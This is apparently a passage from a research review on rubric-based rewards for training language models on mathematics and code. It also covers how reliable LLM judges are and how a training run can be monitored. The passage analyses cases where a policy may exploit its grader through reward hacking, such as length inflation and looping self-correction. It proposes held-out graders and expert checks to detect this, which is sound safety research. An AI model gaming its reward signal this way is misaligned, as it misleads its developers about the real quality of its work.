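In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the worst inflation came from GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader. A grader's accuracy on individual criteria evidently doesn't prevent a policy from writing longer and longer responses.

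The low score of 0.208 probably reflects unfinished answers more than bad ones. On the full test, which allowed eight times as many tokens, all five single-judge models scored at least 0.296. Unfinished answers also make the effect of the length penalty harder to interpret. Adding the penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini almost eliminated overlong answers and slightly raised the score, but the model trained without it was losing marks because the limit cut off some of its answers. Testing both models with the looser limit would show whether the penalty also removes useful content. Liu and colleagues didn't test the penalty with GPT-OSS-120B, where the problem was worst.

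Length can also increase for good reasons. A proof that checks every case is longer than one that skips some, so a rubric that requires every case should produce longer solutions. In mathematics, the looping self-correction that Xie and colleagues found is a clearer sign that a model is exploiting its grader, because it adds text without advancing the argument.

### What a correlation of −0.24 can show

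Mang and colleagues found that their rubric-trained policy also wrote longer solutions than the outcome-trained one. They argue that this isn't hacking, because longer solutions were less likely to be correct (the correlation between length and verified correctness was −0.24), so the policy wasn't gaining from length.

The correlation between length and correctness leaves out the grader's score, so it doesn't support that conclusion. Hacking means the score rises without a matching rise in quality. The correlation could be negative even if length raised the RRM's score without improving the solutions.

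Differences between problems could also produce the whole correlation. Hard problems tend to lead to long solutions and to wrong ones. Suppose 80% of solutions to easy problems and 40% of solutions to hard problems are correct, whatever their length:

| | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 64 of 80 correct (80%) | 16 of 20 correct (80%) |
| Hard problems | 8 of 20 correct (40%) | 32 of 80 correct (40%) |
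| All problems | 72 of 100 correct (72%) | 48 of 100 correct (48%) |

Length makes no difference to correctness within either row of problems, yet the overall correlation between the two is −0.24. This correlation doesn't depend on the RRM's scores, so it would stay the same even if the RRM gave every long solution two extra points.

A useful test would measure whether length raises the grader's score among solutions of equal quality. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates one version on simulated ratings of short written requests. It subtracts the human score from the model's score and finds that the difference grows by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. The simulation had a built-in length bias that earlier checks of consistency and agreement had missed. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports a related test on real ratings, in which language-model judges still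 tended to give longer answers higher scores after the analysis accounted for human scores.

Mang and colleagues already have most of the data for such a test. People labelled 859 solutions, with up to eight per problem. The researchers could score these with the RRM and compare the scores of long and short solutions that have the same problem and label. Expert marks out of 10 would be better than the labels, since a long flawed solution may contain more real progress than a short one. A more direct test would be to add repetition to a solution without changing its mathematics and check whether the RRM's score rises.

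Other results are better evidence against hacking. The rubric-trained policy found right answers to more problems than the outcome-trained one and wrote more solutions that people judged sound. A policy that had mainly learned to exploit its grader would be unlikely to improve on both measures. The RRM could still have a length bias that makes solutions longer than necessary.

### A score that rose and then fell

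A falling training score points to a training problem other than grader exploitation, because successful exploitation would keep the score high. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow complex instructions, with Gemini-3-Flash as the grader. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the fourth and fifth. Answers to the validation prompts also became a third shorter, so there was no sign of length inflation.

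The researchers tested ten checkpoints on 81 validation prompts and chose the best, from step 25. It scored 0.795, up from 0.756 before training. To see whether the gain depended on Gemini as the grader, they had the chosen checkpoint and the untrained model write new answers, which GPT-5.4-mini graded. The gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant.

This could mean that part of the original gain came from fitting Gemini's grading, but the answers had also changed along with the judge, and the researchers had picked the highest of ten scores, which was probably high partly by luck. A smaller gain on new answers would therefore be expected even with the same judge. With only 81 prompts, the second result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.02 to a gain of about 0.06.

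Having both judges grade the same saved answers would separate the effect of the judge from the effect of new answers. The test would also need more prompts, about 160, to reliably detect a gain of 0.039, given how much the second judge's results varied between prompts.

### A procedure for monitoring a run

For a mathematics run like the RRM's, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. **Hold out a second grader.** Choose a model from another family and never use its scores as a reward. For the RRM, that rules out Qwen models and also Gemini, which supplied the scores it learned from. Every 20 steps or so, have both graders mark the same saved solutions to problems outside the training set. Marking 300 solutions each time would add about 3% to the RRM's gradings, even at the lower estimate of 100,000. The second grader should sometimes work without the rubric, or it will miss whatever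 the rubric leaves out.
2. **Track final-answer accuracy beside the rubric score.** A fixed rule can check answers, and no style of writing affects it. Level accuracy isn't a cause for alarm, because better reasoning can raise the rubric score on problems the policy already answers correctly. Falling accuracy is. A run that trains only on proofs can include some problems with final answers in its test set.
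3. **Have experts mark top-scored solutions at intervals.** These are the solutions that training reinforces most, and any that exploit the grader should be among them. The experts shouldn't know which step a solution comes from. With 50 solutions per check, a rise in the flawed share from 10% to 30% would stand out clearly, but a rise to 15% would not. The same marks can show whether length raises the score among solutions of equal quality.
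4. **Stop or retrain when the curves part.** One low reading may be chance, so it is worth repeating the check before acting.

The combination of signals helps to identify the cause:

| Training grader | Held-out grader | Answer accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Level or rising | Real improvement |
| Rising | Falling | Level or falling | The policy is exploiting the training grader |
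| Rising | Rising | Falling | The graders may share a weakness, so expert marks should decide |
| Falling | Falling | Falling | Training is failing for another reason |

When the curves diverge, the simplest response is to return to the checkpoint where the held-out score peaked. Yang, Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this gives most of the benefit of a more elaborate remedy. Their method leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion is always rewarded. With half the criteria left out, the average score late in training was higher than with ordinary training, by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. But the peak scores were close to those of ordinary training: 31.5% against 31.2% for medicine, and 69.8% against 67.5% for science.

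To train beyond the peak, developers have to fix the weakness. They can add the exploiting solutions, marked by experts, to the grader's training data. If the grader was applying the rubrics correctly, they can add a deduction to the rubrics instead. They should not use the held-out grader in this retraining, because a grader trained on its scores could learn to miss the same errors.

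## Testing graders and gains on other benchmarks

A policy's gains can shrink on unfamiliar problems, and a grader's accuracy can change with the problems or with the models that wrote the solutions. The policy and the grader need separate tests, because a policy can improve even with a mediocre grader, and an accurate grader doesn't guarantee that the policy's gains will hold on other benchmarks.

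### Gains on other mathematics benchmarks

Mang and colleagues tested their two policies on AIME 2024, where Verified Pass@1024 rose by 36 points, and on MATH500, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench. The rubric-trained policy did better on every benchmark and at every number of attempts, with or without Gemini's check of the reasoning, and its advantage was larger with the check. They published exact figures only for AIME 2024 and plotted the rest as curves.

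These tests used 40 AMC problems and random samples of 50 from each of the other two benchmarks, so each problem is worth at least 2 points. Mang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on all 500 MATH500 problems and all 675 OlympiadBench problems, with 32 solutions to each, and found the same pattern. They also found it with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They sample twice as many solutions as the attempts they report, so 32 solutions cover up to 16 attempts, where lucky guesses are a much smaller problem than at 1,024.

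The tests are only partly independent of the training. Mang and colleagues don't describe a check for overlap between the Polaris training problems and the test sets, and the base model had probably seen MATH500 already. Both policies share the base model and the training problems, so overlap shouldn't favour either much, but it could make both look better than they are. Ma and colleagues found that o3, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all wrote worse proofs for contest problems published after their training data ended, although the newer problems may also have been harder. The rubric design is also tied to the tests, because the six kinds of flaw came from solutions to problems in the same four benchmarks.

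The bigger concern is that Gemini shaped the training rewards and also judged the test solutions. A policy that had learned to write solutions Gemini rates highly could do well on the verified measure without reasoning better. But the rubric-trained policy also gave more correct final answers and wrote more solutions that people judged sound, and neither result depends on Gemini.

Xie and colleagues measured only final-answer accuracy. These are their results for the eight-billion-parameter policy:

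| Benchmark | Outcome reward | Rubric score for the whole solution | Rubric rewards for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.6% | 57.5% | 61.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 41.4% | 43.2% | 49.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 90.2% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| MATH500 | 92.0% | 92.6% | 94.4% |
| Minerva | 59.6% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 67.8% | 67.5% | 73.2% |

The whole-solution score beat the outcome reward on only four of the six benchmarks. With the 32-billion-parameter policy, it also did better on four, but it did 2.8 points worse on OlympiadBench. Rubric scores therefore didn't help everywhere, whereas they had for Mang and colleagues.

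Some of these differences are probably noise. Xie and colleagues trained another outcome-only policy without asking it to write numbered steps. Its average was within 0.6 points of the first one's, but its scores differed by 3.1 points on AIME 2024, 2.6 on AMC 2023 and 2.2 on Minerva. Of the whole-solution score's gains, only those on AIME 2024 and Minerva are clearly larger than these differences. The step rewards beat the outcome reward on all six benchmarks, by 2.4 to 8.6 points.

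The step rewards outperformed the whole-solution score with all three judges. Average accuracy was 72.5% with GPT-OSS-20B, 70.9% with Qwen3-30B-A3B and 71.0% with the much smaller Qwen3-4B, compared with 69.0% for the whole-solution score. But with Qwen3-4B, accuracy on Minerva fell to 58.5%, slightly below that of the outcome-trained policy.

### Gains outside mathematics

Mang and colleagues tested only mathematics. They suggest that rubrics could also help with programming, where code can pass its tests because the expected outputs are written into it. Xie and colleagues tried rubric rewards on programming, using 12,000 training problems and rubrics made in the same way as for mathematics. Here the outcome reward came from running unit tests, which check whether code gives the expected outputs:

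| Benchmark | Untrained | Unit tests only | Rubric score for the whole solution | Rubric rewards for each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 22.9% | 40.1% | 40.9% | 41.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| MBPP+ | 68.8% | 77.3% | 75.1% | 76.6% |
| TACO | 12.6% | 30.7% | 29.5% | 30.7% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that their gains extend to code. Step rewards did beat whole-solution scores there, but rubrics added very little to the unit tests. On average, the whole-solution score did 0.6 points worse than unit tests alone, and the step rewards did 0.4 points better. The gain on HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, is less than a third of one problem.

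Pass rates may also miss the main benefit. If rubrics made the policy less likely to write code that passes by accident, the improvement would show up only when someone read the code or ran tests the benchmark doesn't include.

*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) found a similar difference between mathematics and coding. In both fields, a language model gave better rewards with a rubric of typical errors than without a rubric. In mathematics but not in coding, the rubric-based rewards were also better than rewards based on known correct results.

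Gains on other benchmarks seem to depend on how closely the test resembles the training. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) trained a policy with rubrics based on scientific documents. The policy improved most on GPQA's science questions and less on two mathematics benchmarks. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a policy to follow complex instructions and tested it on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer follows each instruction. The policy did at least as well as before on eight of nine types of instruction, with the largest gain (4.5 points) on punctuation. This result is useful evidence because the Gemini model that supplied the rewards had no part in the test.

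Tests that use rubrics can overstate a model's improvement. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), ordinary rubric training raised a four-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks by 6.4 points, but its score on MedQA, a medical exam that needs no rubric, fell by 2.6 points. That drop may be chance, because a larger model's score fell by only 0.2 points and results on single benchmarks varied a lot between training runs. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in the smaller model's answers on its main task, where its score for covering the required points rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while its score for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

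### One judge on four benchmarks

Mang and colleagues' human labels also show how well a judge's accuracy carries over to new problems. The 859 labelled solutions all have right answers, and Gemini judged them with the same prompt throughout:

| Benchmark | Flawed, according to people | Sound solutions that Gemini flags | Flawed solutions that Gemini misses | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
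| AIME 2024 | 29 of 71 (41%) | 8 of 42 (19%) | 1 of 29 (3%) | 8 of 36 (22%) |
| AMC 2023 | 107 of 236 (45%) | 17 of 129 (13%) | 2 of 107 (2%) | 17 of 122 (14%) |
| MATH500 | 44 of 316 (14%) | 50 of 272 (18%) | 0 of 44 (0%) | 50 of 94 (53%) |
| OlympiadBench | 124 of 236 (53%) | 18 of 112 (16%) | 6 of 124 (5%) | 18 of 136 (13%) |

Gemini's error rates are similar across benchmarks. It flags 13% to 19% of sound solutions on each, and differences of that size could easily be chance. But only 13% of its flags on OlympiadBench are wrong, compared with more than half on MATH500.

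The reason is that MATH500 has far fewer flawed solutions to find. If q is the share of solutions that are flawed, f the share of sound solutions that the judge flags, and d the share of flawed solutions that it flags, then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − q) / (f(1 − q) + dq)

Putting Gemini's overall rates (f = 16.8% and d = 97.0%) into this formula gives 52% for MATH500 and 13% for OlympiadBench, almost exactly the values in the table. The difference in q therefore explains nearly all of the gap.

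Mang and colleagues describe the judge as stable across datasets, with F1 scores from 0.88 to 0.92 for recognising sound solutions. Its F1 for finding flaws is 0.91 on OlympiadBench but only 0.64 on MATH500.

### Why calibration doesn't carry over

The same thing happens to a calibrated score. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 solutions were sound, and recalibration replaced the scores 2, 6 and 10 with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 80%. Suppose developers use the same grader on an easier benchmark where 80 of 100 solutions are sound. A sound solution still has a 10% chance of scoring 2, 30% of scoring 6 and 60% of scoring 10. For a flawed solution, the chances are still 60%, 30% and 10%.

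| Score | Sound | Flawed | Probability from the old benchmark | Actual share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 10% | 40% |
| 6 | 24 | 6 | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 48 | 2 | 80% | 96% |

The grader scores sound and flawed solutions exactly as before, and its AUC is still 0.825, but its expected calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.26.

Developers can correct for this if they know how common sound solutions are on the new benchmark. The correction works with odds, the number of sound solutions for each flawed one:

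new odds = old odds × (odds on the new benchmark / odds on the old benchmark)

Here the overall odds rise from 40:60 to 80:20, a factor of 6. A score of 2 used to mean odds of 1:9. Multiplying by 6 gives 6:9, or 40%, as in the table.

Without human labels, developers have to estimate the overall share of sound or flawed solutions. The Rogan–Gladen formula can do this from the judge's flags if its error rates carry over. Mang and colleagues' labels allow a test of this. For each benchmark, the middle column below uses Gemini's error rates on the other three:

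| Benchmark | Flagged by Gemini | Corrected estimate of the flawed share | Flawed, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51% | 42% | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 52% | 43% | 45% |
| MATH500 | 30% | 18% | 14% |
| OlympiadBench | 58% | 50% | 53% |

The corrected estimates are all within four points of the human figures, while Gemini's raw count on MATH500 is more than twice the human figure.

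Comparisons between two policies need less correction. Gemini's grading mistakes shrink the difference by a similar factor on all four benchmarks, so a real 10-point rise in the share of sound solutions would show up in its grades as a rise of about 8 points on any of them.

### When the authors change

Two versions of the same small Qwen3 model wrote all 859 solutions, so Gemini's steady error rates show only that new problems did not make its grading worse. Solutions from other models can cause other errors, because each model has its own style and success rate, and a judge can learn to associate one with the other.

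Mahdavi and colleagues at NVIDIA demonstrated this in November 2025 with the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs that people had marked correct or incorrect. They wrote a rule that ignores the mathematics:

1. If the problem contains the word "triangle", call the proof incorrect.
2. Otherwise, if the text contains a line of three hyphens, call the proof correct.
3. Otherwise, call it incorrect.

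The rule judged 65.1% of the 292 test proofs correctly, more than GPT-4.1 (61.4%) and Qwen3-8B (64.4%). It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with three hyphens. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the text reached 75.3%, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. High accuracy on this test is therefore weak evidence that a judge can follow a proof.

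The test is also too noisy to compare strong judges. Its human markers were right an estimated 90.4% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B already agreed with their labels on 87.7% of the proofs.

Mahdavi and colleagues added a test in which such shortcuts don't help. They chose 19 hard problems with final answers and collected equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each from two models, so judging by the topic would give the right verdict only half the time. They looked mainly at precision, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer, because accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake, while rejecting a right one may be justified if the reasoning is unsound.

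They also tried the same judges and prompts on two sets of proofs. One was ProofBench, counting marks of 6 and 7 as sound. The other had 204 proofs from three 2025 contests, and Gemini models had written most of the sound ones. This table shows the share of sound proofs that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Prompt | 2025 contests | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Standard | 100.0% | 91.1% |
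| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Strict | 87.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Standard | 99.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Strict | 45.1% | 26.2% |

These rates, unlike the share of flags that are wrong, don't depend on how many proofs are sound, so the judges' own error rates changed. Some of the drop may come from proofs with a mark of 6, which have small flaws that a strict judge is right to notice. The two sets also differ in their problems and in who wrote the proofs, and either difference could explain the rest.

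Planting errors in correct solutions can vary their quality while keeping the writing style constant. Ospanov and colleagues automated this by giving a model a correct solution, its marking scheme and a target score for each criterion. If the target is full marks, the model can closely paraphrase the original. Otherwise, it adds an error, checks whether the result deserves the target score, and revises until several checks in a row succeed. Because the same model writes the good and bad solutions, topic and formatting should reveal little about the mark. In an audit of 50 of these solutions, the intended mark was within one point of the experts' mark 83% of the time.

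### Does training a judge teach it mathematics?

Mahdavi and colleagues next trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. They tested it on the 2025 contest proofs and the 19 final-answer problems:

| Judge | Accepted proofs that are sound | Sound proofs accepted | Accepted solutions with a right answer | Right answers accepted |
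|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Strict prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Standard prompt, trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Strict prompt, trained | 49.7% | 95.8% | 66.3% | 22.7% |

With the standard prompt, training the judge more than doubled the share of its accepted proofs that were sound. But its precision on final answers rose by only about two points, which is within the variation between runs. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to notice missing justifications and other matters of style without getting better at checking the mathematics.

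The acceptance rates support this. The untrained judge accepted 67% of the right final-answer solutions. Half of the solutions were wrong, so its precision of 60.4% means that it also accepted about 44% of the wrong ones. After training, it was much stricter with both, accepting about 10% of the wrong ones and 17% of the right ones.

The strict prompt alone had nearly the same effect as training. On the contest proofs, it gave slightly better precision than the trained judge with the standard prompt, and training with the strict prompt lowered that precision. On ProofBench, training did better than the strict prompt alone, with an F1 of 0.70 against 0.64. Training also clearly helps by making the choice of prompt matter much less.

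### Why marking schemes helped in one study and not another

Ma and colleagues found that marking schemes greatly improved their graders, while Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that rubrics made no significant difference to judging proofs. These are the second team's results with the standard prompt, before training:

| Judge | 2025 contests (F1) | ProofBench (F1) | Final answers (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
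| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.37 → 0.39 | 0.55 → 0.71 | 60.4% → 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.80 | 86.2% → 99.6% |

In each pair, the first number is without a rubric and the second is with one. We can learn little about marking schemes from the large gains in the last column, because the "rubric" for those problems was just the correct answer, so the judge only had to compare two answers.

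The other two columns show that the gain depends heavily on the data. With the same prompt and yes-or-no verdicts, the Qwen judge gained 16 points of F1 on ProofBench but only 2 on the contest proofs. One likely reason is that the ProofBench experts had used the same schemes as the judge. The contest proofs were also harder to judge, and few of them were sound. Even with the rubric, about three quarters of the contest proofs that Qwen accepted were flawed.

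Weaker judges also benefit more, because they have more mistakes to correct. On ProofBench, the scheme reduced the number of flawed proofs that Qwen accepted from about 133 to 52, and the number that GPT-OSS-120B accepted from about 26 to 19. Ma and colleagues saw the same tendency with graded marks, where a marking scheme alone cut the average error by 1.5 points for DeepSeek-R1 and by 0.6 for the more accurate o3.

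Some improvements in grading show up in graded marks but not in pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose a proof deserves 1 point, and a grader gives it 4 without the scheme and 1 with it. The error falls by three points, but if the pass mark is 6, the proof fails either way. More than three quarters of the ProofBench proofs scored below 6, so much of the benefit that Ma and colleagues measured could disappear when the marks become verdicts. They could check this by converting their existing marks to pass or fail at 6 and comparing the gains.

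Using rubrics in training gave equally mixed results. On ProofBench, the judge trained and tested with rubrics had the highest F1 of the trained versions (0.77). On the contest proofs, it scored 0.57, while a judge trained without rubrics scored 0.69. That second judge scored 0.73 when it received a rubric just for the test. GPT-OSS-120B had written the training rubrics from reference proofs, so the first judge may have learned to rely on features of those rubrics that the contest rubrics lacked.

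The two teams also disagree about choosing the best of several proofs. Ma and colleagues found that 0–7 marks worked much better than yes-or-no verdicts, while Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent advantage. But they averaged 32 verdicts per proof, which gives a graded score too. Marks out of seven still did better at finding the best proof when none was fully correct, as was the case for 15 of the 29 problems in Ma and colleagues' set.

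### When almost every proof is wrong

Hard problems are the most difficult test for a judge that sometimes accepts flawed work. Mahdavi and colleagues collected 48 GPT-OSS proofs of the two hardest problems from the 2025 USAMO, selected by various methods, and had GPT-5 grade them. All 48 proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7.

GPT-5 was therefore right 85% of the time, but every proof it accepted was flawed. If one proof in ten had been sound and GPT-5 had accepted all the sound ones, 57% of the accepted proofs would still have been flawed. Neither taking a majority of five verdicts nor giving GPT-5 a correct solution solved the problem.
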